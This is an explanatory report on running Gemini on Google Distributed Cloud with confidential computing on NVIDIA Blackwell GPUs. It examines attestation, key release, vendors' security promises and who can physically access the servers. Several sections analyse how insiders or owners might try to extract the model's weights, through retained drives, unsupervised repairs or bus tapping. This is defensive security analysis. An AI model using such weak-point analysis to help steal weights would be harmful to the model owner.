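# Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud with confidential NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs

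## What Google offers and how confidential computing works

Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, is closed. Customers normally use it without holding the model itself, by sending text, images or sound over the internet to Google's data centers, where Gemini runs and returns an answer. In April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own buildings, on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. They would do this through Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), Google's product line for running its cloud software outside its own data centers. Blackwell is the generation of NVIDIA GPUs (the processors that do most of an AI model's arithmetic) that followed Hopper.

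The demand comes from organizations that are not allowed to send their data out. When NVIDIA announced its part in the project, it named hospital patient records, bank customers' transactions and classified government papers as examples of such data. Shirodkar (2025), who headed GDC, wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that these organizations had been limited to open models, which anyone can download, and that most had to put the hardware and software together themselves. Shirodkar was promoting Google's product, but Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, described the demand in similar terms. He told CIO Dive in August 2025 that large companies hold certain data, and run certain programs, that they will always keep out of the cloud. Dekate added that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered anything comparable at that time.

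Google, in turn, does not want to give away its model, but running Gemini on a customer's server puts a working copy in a building that Google does not control. The companies address both worries with confidential computing, a hardware protection that shields data and code from the machine's operator while they are in use.

### Why the server needs a readable copy of the model

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model's answers are good. The weights are the expensive part, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model without paying its developer. They can also alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. GDC customers can run Gemma, Google's family of open models, as well as Gemini. Google publishes Gemma's weights but keeps Gemini's private.

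Encryption alone cannot solve the problem, because a processor has to calculate with the weights. In one small step of such a calculation, a GPU might multiply two inputs, 2 and 3, by their weights, 0.5 and −1, and add the results: 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. If the weights were still encrypted, the GPU would multiply the inputs by what look like random numbers, and the sum would be meaningless. Cryptographers have methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for a large language model.

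The server must decrypt the weights before Gemini can answer anything. A language model builds its answer piece by piece and uses the weights for each piece, so the decrypted weights stay in memory for as long as the service runs. In the version of the product that Google Cloud documents in most detail, one deployment is one server with eight GPUs, so everything a thief would need to run the model is in use on that server.

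### Confidential computing

Encryption has long protected data on disk and in transit over a network. In *From clicks to clusters*, Young and Lugani present confidential computing as the way to close the remaining gap by protecting data in use.

Operators usually divide a large server into virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers, each with its own operating system and share of the memory. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and allocates their memory. On an ordinary server, an administrator who controls the hypervisor can read any data the virtual machines are working on, including decrypted weights and patient records, and the software inside them cannot prevent it.

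A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes that power away from the administrator. It is a protected area of the processor, with memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), uses the server's main processor to encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a key that software cannot extract, and to block the hypervisor from reading that memory. Google Cloud describes the effect as protection from "the underlying host and hypervisor". The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and can switch it off at any time.

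Gemini does most of its arithmetic on the GPUs, though, which are separate chips with their own memory. A TEE on the main processor would therefore be of little use if the weights left it in readable form on their way to a GPU. When Google announced general availability, it named Intel TDX as the protection for the main processors and NVIDIA's confidential computing as the protection for the GPUs.

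Attestation lets a remote party check that a virtual machine is confidential before releasing the weights to it. Without this check, an operator could start an ordinary virtual machine, call it confidential and ask for the weights. While the virtual machine starts, the processor computes fingerprints of the software it loads, which are short codes that change if even one bit of the software changes. It puts these fingerprints into a report with details of the hardware and its security settings. The report carries a digital signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The remote party verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved. It can also send a random number beforehand and require the report to include it, which stops the operator from reusing an old report.

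A model owner can then make the decryption key depend on the result. Suppose that Google owns the model, a hospital owns the data, and a hosting company operates the machine. In outline, the method goes like this:

1. Google encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The encrypted file goes to the server, where the hosting company can copy it or delete it but cannot read it.
2. The hosting company starts a confidential virtual machine with software that Google has prepared.
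3. The processor takes the software's fingerprints, and the virtual machine sends Google the signed report.
4. Google checks the report. If the hardware is genuine and the fingerprints match, Google sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. If the hosting company has added, say, a routine that copies the weights to a disk, the fingerprints differ and Google withholds the key.
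5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and loads the model.
6. The hospital checks a report of its own, opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, and sends its records through it. The hosting company carries the traffic but cannot read it.

A thief can't use the encrypted file without the key, so the safety of the weights depends on the check in step 4 and on how well the hardware protects the key and the weights afterward. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so a program with the right fingerprint can still have a bug that leaks memory. The hospital must either inspect the program or take somebody's word that it doesn't pass the records on. Everyone involved must also trust Intel and NVIDIA, because a forged signature would defeat the whole sequence.

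GDC also reverses the usual roles. In Google's public cloud, Google operates the machine, and customers use confidential computing to protect their data there; Young and Lugani mention medical data and transfers of personal data from Europe to the United States. On GDC, Google's model runs on a machine in someone else's building. Often the same organization owns the data and operates the machine, for example a ministry with a server in its own basement. The ministry then needs little protection from the operator, and Google has the most to lose from a dishonest administrator.

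Public documentation confirms that Gemini on GDC follows much of this method in the version that stays linked to Google. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, confidential virtual machines and attestation protect "model weights and prompt data in use". The more technical Google Cloud page adds that the check repeats for as long as the server runs, as a "heartbeat" between the server and Google. That page does not explain where Google keeps the key or what has to happen before the server receives it.

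### The air-gapped and the connected form

GDC air-gapped has no connection to the internet or to Google, and is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. It comes as full data center racks or as rugged portable machines for use in the field. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling and draws up a design, and a hardware vendor ships the finished racks. Somebody then downloads the software on a machine with internet access, carries it inside on a portable drive, and compares checksums to check that the files arrived intact. When Google announced the Gemini offer, this form of GDC already had US government authorization for Secret and Top Secret missions, according to Shirodkar. Its isolation makes the weights harder to protect, because a server with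 no connection to Google cannot send Google a report over the network and wait for a key.

GDC connected stays linked to Google, which manages the software remotely. For Gemini, the customer buys a Google-certified server and connects it to the local network. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes the result as a "turnkey software solution" in which the model runs in confidential virtual machines on the customer's hardware and the customer's applications send requests to an address inside the building. The data stays in the building, but the attestation traffic leaves it. If the connection's heartbeat fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns. A customer who needs Gemini to keep working through a long network failure would need to consider the air-gapped form.

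### From the announcement to December 2026

Google releases most cloud products first in public preview, when customers can try them but Google still considers them unfinished, and then in general availability, when it considers them ready for ordinary use. The two forms of GDC have moved through these stages at different speeds.

- On 9 April 2025 Google and NVIDIA announced Gemini on GDC. Shirodkar promised a public preview for the third quarter of the year. The hardware was to be NVIDIA's DGX B200 and HGX B200 systems, both with Blackwell GPUs, which customers could buy from Dell.
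- On 27 August 2025 Gemini became generally available on GDC air-gapped, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). (CIO Dive put the announcement a day later.) The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and the platform used both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Google planned to open the service country by country.
- On 3 September 2025 the public preview on GDC connected began, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). It was visibly a preview. Google warned that attempts to deploy a model might fail from time to time, and customers who wanted to switch off a project had to contact Google to do it.
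- On 22 April 2026 connected customers got the latest Gemini Flash models on Blackwell, again in preview. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, named the HGX B200 and the newer HGX B300, and noted that air-gapped customers already had this support.
- At the end of October 2026 Google updated the air-gapped form. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash and the HGX B300 were now generally available there, while a tool for searching an organization's own documents with Gemini was in preview.

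The status of the connected form at the start of December 2026 is less certain. In June 2026 its release notes still had only one entry, from September 2025, and there is no known announcement since then that it has left preview. It is safer for buyers to assume it is still in preview until Google confirms otherwise.

The connected documentation had also fallen behind the announcements. In June 2026, two months after Sambi's post, Google Cloud still specified a Dell server with eight H200 GPUs, which belong to the Hopper generation, and listed Gemini 2.5 Flash as the only model. The most detailed public account of how Google protects Gemini on a customer's server therefore describes a Hopper machine. Much of it may also apply to Blackwell, but the page does not establish this.

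Google Cloud Dedicated, a separate product that is easy to confuse with GDC, is a cloud that local partner companies run for customers in Europe and elsewhere. The partners can keep it running for up to twelve months without contact with Google. In November 2026, the Taiwanese journalist 葉 reported in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (2026) that Google plans to bring Gemini to this cloud. Google has given no launch date.

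### The customers

Three of the five customers that Google named in August 2025 are Singapore government agencies. The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT) works on defense and security. An introductory Google Cloud e-book shows that CSIT had agreed to pilot the air-gapped product years earlier, when it was called GDC Hosted. CSIT's deputy chief executive told Google that the agency had helped to shape the plans for the product and test its deployment, and that it planned to build AI agents for national security work. GovTech is the government's technology agency, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) serves the country's home affairs and public safety services. The other two customers are KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications operator, and Liquid C2, which sells cloud and cybersecurity services to regulated industries.

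In Sambi's post of April 2026, the chief executive of Samsung SDS, the Korean group's IT company, described using Gemini on GDC to analyze factory sensor data, both to predict when machines will need maintenance and to control quality. On the same day, Cirrascale (2026), a cloud company in San Diego, announced that it would host Gemini on GDC in its own data centers for public bodies and enterprises. This is an example of the three-party case, since Google's model and a customer's data are on a machine in a third company's building.

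These statements are good evidence that organizations with strict rules want the product, but weak evidence about its security. Google and its partners published them as endorsements, and most of the 2025 statements describe what customers hoped to do; only Samsung SDS reported results. The customers praised control over their own data, but none mentioned confidential computing or how Google protects Gemini's weights on the server.

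## Checking what Google, NVIDIA and Dell promised about the weights

Google, NVIDIA and Dell have said more about protecting Gemini than their customers have, though mostly in passing. They wrote their announcements for buyers, who worry about their own patient records and bank transactions and have little reason to care whether Google loses its weights. Google also gains nothing by advertising that it guards its model against its own customers. If a sales post doesn't mention the weights, that is therefore weak evidence that they are unprotected. But anyone judging the protection has only a few scattered sentences to work from, so their exact wording matters.

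To evaluate a security promise, we need to know which attackers it covers. A curious administrator might misuse a legitimate login, for example by making the hypervisor copy a virtual machine's memory. A remote intruder might break in over the network using a stolen password or an unpatched bug. An owner with tools could open the server and attach equipment to the memory or to the connections between chips.

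Confidential computing protects the weights best against the administrator. It also stops an intruder who has taken over the host's software, but not one who exploits a bug in the program inside the confidential virtual machine. Whether it stops the owner depends on details of the chips that Google, NVIDIA and Dell did not discuss when they made their promises.

### NVIDIA and Google in April 2025

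NVIDIA made the earliest promise about the model. On the day of the announcement, it wrote that its confidential computing "secures sensitive code in the Gemini models from unauthorized access and data leaks". "Code" is an odd word here, because most of what is worth stealing in Gemini is in the weights. A strict reader could conclude that NVIDIA promised nothing about the weights.

That reading is probably too strict. Anne Hecht, who wrote the post, added that "model owners can protect against unauthorized access or tampering" and that customers could "safeguard AI models and data". Google is the model owner here, and the weights are the obvious thing for it to protect. But by "can protect", NVIDIA meant that it sells the means to do so, not that Google uses them on every server and has set them up correctly.

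Hecht was more definite about customers' data, saying customers would have "technical assurance" that nobody could view or modify their prompts or the data they used for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples). This is a little puzzling, because on the same day Shirodkar advised customers to have the system look up their documents for each question, "eliminating the need for fine tuning". NVIDIA may have been describing what its technology can do in general rather than what Google had built with it.

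Nobody from Google promised, in Shirodkar's post or in NVIDIA's, that the weights would be safe. Shirodkar did not mention the weights, and used "security" mostly to mean that customers' data stays in the building. The words "confidential computing" occur in Shirodkar's post only in a quotation from Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, who said that with this technology GDC "enhances privacy and security". In NVIDIA's post, Sachin Gupta, a Google Cloud vice president, praised confidential computing, but as something that helps customers to "innovate securely".

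Shirodkar came closest to a promise about the weights, claiming that air-gapped GDC "provides the highest levels of security and compliance" alongside news of its authorization for Secret and Top Secret missions. The authorization is evidence that the system protects the government's secrets. An agency approving a system for its own files wants to know whether foreign spies or disloyal employees could read them, and has little reason to check whether the agency itself could copy Gemini.

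When the air-gapped version went on sale in August 2025, Google itself wrote that the platform supports Intel's and NVIDIA's protections to keep sensitive data from tampering and leaks. Weights might count as sensitive data. But a platform can support confidential computing without using it for every program, and Google did not state that Gemini on an air-gapped site always runs in a confidential virtual machine. The introduction to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation* stresses "complete physical and logical isolation", which keeps outsiders away from the server but does not protect against people who already work in the building.

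### Dell's encrypted path

Dell builds the server that Google certified for the connected form. In an undated post for Dell, Ihab Tarazi, a chief technology officer there, wrote that encryption covers both the model and the customer's data "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". This promise, the most technical of the group, concerns the transfer from the main processors to the GPUs. If Tarazi is right, an administrator who controls the host, or an owner with the tools to tap the connection, would get only encrypted data instead of readable weights.

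However, the phrase "to GPU memory" leaves unclear whether the weights are still encrypted once they arrive.

Tarazi also wrote that "model attestation" allows enterprises to "trust model integrity". Integrity means that nobody has altered the model, which matters to a hospital that relies on its answers. Copying the weights doesn't alter them, so this promise could hold even if someone stole the model.

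According to Tarazi, end-to-end security takes careful design in the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine), the operating system and the device drivers. Tarazi thus identified places where the protection could fail, but did not explain what Dell and Google had done about each. The post's only footnote cites NVIDIA's own projection to support a claim about speed.

In a 2026 text for the website of WWT, a technology reseller, Dell wrote that confidential computing lets models and data "remain encrypted in use", "preventing tampering or exfiltration at every level". The weights cannot literally remain encrypted in use, because the GPU has to decrypt them before it calculates. Dell presumably means that they are encrypted in memory and readable only inside the chip. Taken literally, "at every level" would cover tampering or exfiltration by the owner with tools, which makes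 this the broadest promise from any of the companies.

Dell cited no test to support the claim. It also carelessly described the infrastructure as ready, although it said in the same text that the servers would arrive "in the second half of this year". A buyer shouldn't rely much on the phrase "at every level" unless Dell explains in writing what it means.

### Google's documentation and NVIDIA's later posts

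Google's only promise about the weights is a line in its connected documentation about "model weights and prompt data in use". In September 2026, the line appeared on the documentation's front page as the description of a training item. None of the other statements uses the word "weights". The line seems to be newer than the product. In October 2025, Google Cloud's introduction to the same documentation described only a way to run Gemini on a customer's "own dedicated hardware".

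This line is better evidence than the partners' posts because it comes from Google, which owns the model and wrote the software, and because it specifically mentions the weights. But it covers only weights "in use". Weights on a disk, or on their way to the building, need other protection.

Customers can disconnect the internet and see whether the missing heartbeat shuts Gemini down after 30 minutes, as Google Cloud says it will. A shutdown would confirm that the heartbeat is real, but it wouldn't show that an administrator is unable to read the weights during those 30 minutes or at any other time.

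NVIDIA stopped mentioning the model in connection with GDC. Kumar's 2025 follow-up post, *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*, says only that "user prompts and fine-tuning data remain protected". Buck's April 2026 post, *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, repeats this and adds that unauthorized parties, "including the infrastructure operators", cannot see or alter the data. This is the only promise that names an attacker. Buck's next paragraph lists "AI models" among the things that NVIDIA's technology helps to protect, but that sentence is about virtual machines in Google's public cloud.

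The change is probably in emphasis. Buck wrote that Gemini itself runs "in a protected environment", and it would be hard to hide prompts from the operator while leaving the weights readable in the same virtual machine. But anyone quoting NVIDIA on the safety of the model on GDC has to use the April 2025 post, which predates the product.

### Which attackers the promises cover

The table shows how each promise applies to the three attackers. Where a company named no attacker, the third column gives an inference from the company's wording and how confidential computing works.

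| Who and when | What they promised about the model | Attackers covered | What would verify it | Is that public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, April 2025 | Secures "sensitive code"; owners can prevent access and tampering | Administrator: yes. Intruder: if only the host is compromised. Owner with tools: unclear | An outside test of a Blackwell server running Gemini with the protection switched on | No known test |
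| Shirodkar for Google, April 2025 | Nothing specific | None named | Nothing to verify for the weights | Does not apply |
| Google, August 2025 | Platform supports protection of "sensitive data" | Administrator and intruder, if Gemini uses the feature | A statement that air-gapped Gemini always runs in a confidential virtual machine | No known statement |
| Dell, undated | Encrypted from system memory to GPU memory | Administrator: yes. Owner with tools: on the path between the memories | Recordings of the signals on that path, made by an independent laboratory | No known recordings for this server |
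| Google Cloud, by September 2026 | Protects "model weights" in use | Administrator: yes. Intruder: if only the host is compromised. Owner with tools: unclear | The approved software fingerprints, the rule for releasing the key, and an audit of both | Only the heartbeat rule |
| Buck for NVIDIA, April 2026 | Gemini runs in a "protected environment"; only customers' data is named | Operators of the infrastructure | An attestation report that the customer can check | No known example |
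| Dell, 2026 | No tampering or exfiltration "at every level" | All three, if taken literally | An attempt by outside experts to extract the weights with the server in their hands | No known attempt |

Outside researchers have tested the underlying Intel and NVIDIA technology on other machines, and their results are relevant to several rows. Those results cannot replace a test of the Gemini server, because Google chooses the software, the settings and the conditions for releasing the key. The most useful single document for a buyer or regulator would be Google's rule for releasing the key, which would show whether a server must prove that the GPU protection is on before it receives readable weights.

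### Blackwell came late to connected customers

The promises also apply to different hardware. Google had promised air-gapped customers a public preview in the third quarter of 2025, but it went straight to general availability in August. It did not specify whether Gemini ran on Hopper or Blackwell GPUs at a given site.

Connected customers waited longer for Blackwell, which Sambi announced for them on 22 April 2026, almost seven months after the promised quarter had ended. In June 2026 Google Cloud still certified only the H200 server for the connected preview and warned that the software does not run on any other configuration. By those instructions, a customer who had bought a B200 server from Dell because of the April 2025 announcement could not have used it for the preview.

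Even that date is uncertain. Sambi wrote that the models were "now available (in preview)" on the B200 and B300. But Dell scheduled its own B300 server for the second half of the year, and as of June Google Cloud had not added Blackwell to the release notes. Google may have started with a few customers, or with B200 machines. None of the companies has explained the discrepancy, so a buyer should ask Google for the current list of certified servers.

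Google has not explained the delay either. Part of the reason may be that confidential computing on Blackwell was still new in Google's own data centers. In April 2026, Buck described a preview there, which used a different Blackwell chip, as the first confidential offering of Blackwell GPUs "in the cloud". A year earlier, Hecht had written that Google Cloud would be among the first to offer such protection "across every environment".

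The delay matters for the weights because NVIDIA made its promise about Blackwell, while Google's detailed documentation describes Hopper. The B300, which Lagonsin reported as a finished product, runs on the air-gapped version of GDC, for which Google has published the least about how it protects the model.

### How capable the delivered models are

Shirodkar also promised "Google's most capable models" without naming one. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* took this to mean Gemini 2.5 Pro, and called it the first proprietary frontier model organizations could run on their own premises. Pro is the flagship of Google's several Gemini lines, and Flash is cheaper to run. Air-gapped customers got both 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash in August 2025, so Google kept this promise to them at launch.

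In June 2026 Google Cloud listed only one model for the connected version, "Gemini 2.5 Flash 128k". The suffix presumably means that the model can take in about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, roughly an eighth of the "million-token contexts" Shirodkar had advertised in the announcement. Dell now advertises more than a million tokens for Gemini 3 Flash on its B300 server.

Google's descriptions stayed ambitious in 2026. Sambi wrote of "flagship Gemini models", and the chief executive of Cirrascale spoke of "the most advanced Gemini models", but Sambi announced the latest Flash models for connected customers. In late October air-gapped customers got Gemini 3.5 Flash as a finished product. By then Google had launched newer models in its own cloud, including Gemini 3.6 Flash in July (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival*) and two Gemini 3.8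 models in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities*). In the fall, Google Cloud presented Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model.

Part of this gap was unrelated to GDC. Constantin noted in July that Google was still delaying Gemini 3.5 Pro, so public cloud customers were waiting for it too. But there is no known announcement of Gemini 4, or of any Pro model after 2.5 Pro, on GDC.

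One possible explanation is the model's size, because in the connected form a single server with eight GPUs has to hold the whole model. Dell's plan to support clusters of several servers suggests that customers have been running into that limit. Google might also be reluctant to put its best weights in buildings it does not control, which would suggest that it doubts the protection. However, Google released 2.5 Pro to air-gapped customers in 2025, which counts against this second explanation.

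Whatever the reason, the choice of model limits what a thief could gain. Someone who extracted the weights from an air-gapped server running Gemini 3.5 Flash would get a capable model that Google had already surpassed, but not Gemini 4 Argon.

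## Choosing a deployment: who owns, operates and repairs the server

Anyone who wants to steal Gemini's weights needs access to the server, and the two forms of GDC give that access to different people. Sambi described the air-gapped form as running on "purpose-built, Google-supplied hardware", and the connected form as software that Google manages "on your own hardware". This is a fair summary, but it doesn't specify who replaces a broken GPU or keeps disks removed from the server.

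The two forms also differ in size. A connected deployment is one server, about 26 centimeters high and 113 kilograms in weight. The smallest air-gapped data center described in Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Racks* has three racks with 22 servers, plus a fourth rack with seven more for the system's operators. The datasheet describes Hopper GPUs, so a Blackwell site will differ in detail.

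Some customers have little choice. An agency whose rules forbid any link to the internet can't use the connected form. In July 2026, the connected form was still a preview, available in 15 countries and only for evaluation and testing, according to Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API*. So a hospital that wanted to use Gemini for real patients on its own premises had to take the air-gapped form.

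The table compares the two forms job by job. The infrastructure operator is the organization that runs an air-gapped site. "Not public" means that Google is not known to have published an answer.

| Job | GDC air-gapped | GDC connected, for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the hardware | Google designs the system and a hardware vendor ships it | The customer buys a certified server from Dell |
| Owning it | Not public | The customer |
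| Housing it | The customer or a partner | The customer or a hosting company |
| Installing the software | The infrastructure operator | Google |
| Daily administration | The infrastructure operator | Google, remotely |
| Replacing failed parts | The infrastructure operator is responsible; the vendor's technicians probably do much of the work | The customer is responsible; Dell sends a technician |
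| Keeping failed disks | Not public; vendors offer to destroy them | The customer |

### Who runs an air-gapped site

Google divides the people who work with air-gapped GDC into three groups. According to Google Cloud's *Security*, the infrastructure operator is the system's highest-level administrator and runs it day to day. The platform administrator works for the customer and decides who may use which resources and data. The application operator, also on the customer's side, builds and runs programs within the limits the platform administrator sets.

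At a hospital, the platform administrator might give the radiology department its own area of the system, and an application operator there might write a program that sends scans to Gemini. Neither needs to enter the server room, but the infrastructure operator does. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the infrastructure operator's typical duties as testing and setting up the hardware, installing updates and responding to incidents, though organizations divide the work differently. Only the infrastructure operator can use the management network, a physically separate network for changing the settings of servers, storage and switches, and Google allows its use only in exceptional cases.

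Who may be the infrastructure operator is therefore the most important question about an air-gapped site. Google Cloud's answer in *Security* is that it "could be Google, a contracted third party or the customer", depending on the customer's sovereignty rules. Its other descriptions don't quite agree:

- Google Cloud's *Fully air-gapped*, the old e-book about GDC Hosted, lists self-operated, partner-operated and Google-operated sites.
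- Google Cloud's *Zero Trust Strategy* (2025) repeats that the customer can fill the role, but describes only the Google-operated and partner-operated arrangements.
- Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, a product page from 2025, offers operation by Google, by a partner or by both.
- In a newer security overview, which was online in November 2026, Google Cloud no longer named the candidates.

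By Google's published definition, a customer can be its own infrastructure operator, though Google seems to sell the other arrangements more actively. All of this concerns air-gapped GDC in general. Google could reasonably require that it or an approved partner operate any site that holds Gemini's weights, but it has published no such rule.

Two European examples show how much the arrangement can vary. In Luxembourg, Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a service that two European companies operate in the data centers of a third, LuxConnect. Customers can't bring their own hardware, and their staff may never come near the servers. In Germany, Arvato Systems offers to run air-gapped GDC in the customer's own data center. The company advertises "no third-party access", but Arvato would be a third party with the highest administrator rights.

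Google gives customers more control over the portable version. According to Google Cloud, Google or its delegates install the system and hand it over, and the customer then does some of the infrastructure operator's work. Google Cloud also states that US Defense Department customers have "sole custody" of the portable machine. This is little direct evidence about the weights, because the Blackwell systems Google has named for Gemini are data center machines. But it shows that Google is willing to leave some air-gapped hardware entirely in a customer's custody.

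It is also unclear who owns the racks in a full air-gapped data center. Google Cloud calls them "Google-engineered hardware", but a company can engineer and supply a machine without owning it. If Google keeps ownership, it can demand the servers back when the contract ends, and it has a stronger legal case against a customer who opens one without permission. If the customer owns them, Google needs another way to make sure no copy of Gemini remains on them after the contract ends. A regulator should ask to see the ownership terms in the contract.

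### Staffing and clearance rules

Google has published some rules for people who work on air-gapped sites, but few details. Google Cloud's *Security* says everyone who handles GDC hardware has passed a background check. This appears in a passage about the centers where Google's partners assemble the racks, so it may not cover a customer's own technicians who service the hardware years later. The old e-book says hardware vendors can provide cleared personnel for maintenance, and according to the 2025 product page, customers can set citizenship and security clearance requirements for operators.

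When an administrator needs unusually broad access, for example to repair a broken system, Google Cloud requires several people to approve it and two to be present. The access is temporary, the system logs what the administrator does, and the account is reset afterward. Administrators in the operations center also have to log in with a hardware token.

Google expects the building to have guards around the clock, cameras throughout, and physical checks at the door. It has not published which clearance level an infrastructure operator needs, who carries out the background checks, or whether Google can reject a person the customer has chosen.

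These are sensible rules, but Google wrote them mainly to protect the customer's data. In its November 2026 overview, Google promises that people do hardware work "without accessing sensitive customer workload data", but does not mention the model. This matters most when the customer operates the site. A two-person rule works well against one dishonest employee, because the second person can refuse to take part or report it, but it works badly when the employer wants the model's weights, because both people and the guards work for that employer.

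A Google-operated site is better protected in this respect because Google's staff run the system and would have a good chance of noticing that somebody had opened a server. The customer still owns the building, but would have to deceive or exclude the people who work there every day. We can therefore say little about how exposed the weights are to the customer if we know only that a site is air-gapped.

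### Who looks after a connected server

For the connected form, the customer buys the server "directly from Dell" and then orders the software from Google. (In April 2025, Google Cloud was still telling customers they could buy the hardware "through Google or your preferred channels".) According to Google Cloud, Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, while the customer is responsible for "procuring, deploying, and maintaining" the hardware.

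Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (Tarazi, 2025) describes the same division, in which Dell Services installs the hardware in the customer's data center, Google deploys and updates the software, and Dell "ensures hardware reliability and performance". Dell kept this division in its 2026 text about the B300 server. During the preview, a Google technician visits to install the software. If something breaks later, the customer reports it in Google's issue tracker for partners, according to Google Cloud's *Support for Gemini on GDC connected API on Distributed Cloud connected*.

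The arrangement has an advantage for Google because its own staff administer the host's software, including the hypervisor, and the customer's staff officially have no login for it. But the customer physically has the machine and can unplug, move or open it at any time.

#### Is the hardware "Google-managed"?

Google contradicts itself on who maintains the hardware. Its overview, last updated on 29 July 2026, makes the customer responsible. But in September 2026 Google offered "dedicated Google-managed hardware" on the front page of the Gemini documentation, and in October 2026 its page for the whole product line said that customers could have private AI models "without having to manage the underlying physical hardware". In October 2025, the front page had described the hardware as the customer's own. It is unclear whether Google changed this wording deliberately.

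The phrase "Google-managed hardware" on the Gemini page seems more likely to be a careless mistake. Google also sells ordinary GDC connected servers, which are much smaller Dell machines for shops, factories and similar sites. According to Google Cloud's *How Distributed Cloud connected works*, Google or a certified integrator (a company that assembles and installs systems for customers) delivers and maintains these. The phrase describes them accurately, and somebody may have copied it to the Gemini page. Even for the ordinary machines, Google Cloud takes responsibility only for hardware that customers buy from Google, while customers who buy from an integrator are responsible for their own.

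The overview is also more specific than the front page, and it fits the order instructions and Dell's account. Until Google corrects one of the pages, buyers should assume that they will maintain the Gemini server themselves, and should get the division of work in writing.

The mix-up could also give a false impression of the server's physical protection. Google Cloud's *Security best practices* describes a sensor in Google's ordinary connected servers that immediately alerts both the customer and Google if an unauthorized person opens a server. Ports for USB and similar equipment stay disabled except during servicing. The installation requirements for the Gemini server mention neither measure. Dell may well build in a similar sensor, but Google has not promised that it would receive the alert.

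### Dell's repairs and the drives that stay behind

The hardware order includes Dell's service terms. The parts list in Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* includes 36 months of Dell support with next-business-day on-site service, and ProDeploy Plus for installation. It also includes a warning that the machine is heavy and that repairing it without a lifting cart may lead to delays or extra fees.

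If a GPU fails, a Dell technician might arrive the next day with a replacement. The customer lets the technician in and may or may not watch the repair. Google has published no rule that it must approve the visit or that anyone must supervise it.

Replacing a GPU means switching the server off, which interrupts the attestation heartbeat, so Google would probably notice that something had happened. But the interruption looks much the same whether a technician is fitting a GPU, the internet connection has failed, or the owner is attaching equipment to the memory. A technician can usually replace a power supply or a drive of this type while the server runs, without interrupting the heartbeat.

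The list also contains "Keep Your Hard Drive For Enterprise", again for 36 months. This option lets the customer keep a failed drive that the manufacturer replaces under warranty. Normally the manufacturer takes it back. Hospitals and banks like such terms because they don't want a drive that may still contain readable records to leave the building.

The option carries a risk for Google. The documented server has eight large drives, and six of them hold data for the confidential virtual machines that run Gemini. Google has not listed what is on them, but they probably hold a stored copy of the model. A customer could therefore keep old drives that contain encrypted parts of Gemini, which the heartbeat can't reach. The drives encrypt themselves, so a thief would need the keys. But the encryption has to hold for as long as the drives exist, and that may be years after the customer has stopped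 using Gemini. If a key leaked during that time, somebody with the drives could use it to decrypt what they hold.

Google has a stricter procedure for its ordinary connected machines. Before an on-site repair, Google or the integrator removes all the storage. The customer then keeps it until the repair is finished, or the repairer wipes it and sends it to be destroyed. Google could require customers to destroy failed drives from the Gemini server too, but it has published no such requirement.

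The parts list has no matching option for GPUs or memory modules, so these presumably go back to Dell when they fail. This is a limited concern because both lose their contents soon after the power goes off.

At an air-gapped site, hardware vendors can destroy drives at the customer's request. The drives also encrypt themselves with keys from a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, so deleting a drive's key makes its data unreadable. Google Cloud gives the infrastructure operator control of some drive keys and the customer control of others. This arrangement helps customers keep outsiders away from their files, but it doesn't protect Gemini's weights from the people who control the keys unless Google has encrypted the weights separately.

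### Who can touch the machine, and what they could try

The table lists the people with access to the hardware in each form.

| Who | GDC air-gapped | GDC connected, for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Controls the room; may also be the infrastructure operator | Controls the room; usually owns the server and can open it |
| Infrastructure operator | Regular access to the servers; access to the management network only in exceptional cases | This role does not exist; Google and the customer share the work |
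| Customer's platform administrators and application operators | No access to the hardware, unless the customer also operates the site | No access needed to use Gemini |
| Vendor's technicians | During delivery and repairs | Dell's staff, during installation and repairs |
| Google's staff | Every day if Google operates the site; otherwise mainly for planning and support | One visit to install the software, then remote access |

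If a hosting company such as Cirrascale runs the building, its staff take the place of the connected customer's in the first row.

Confidential computing is supposed to protect the weights from everyone who has this access. If it failed, the risk to the weights would depend on what each person could do with the server.

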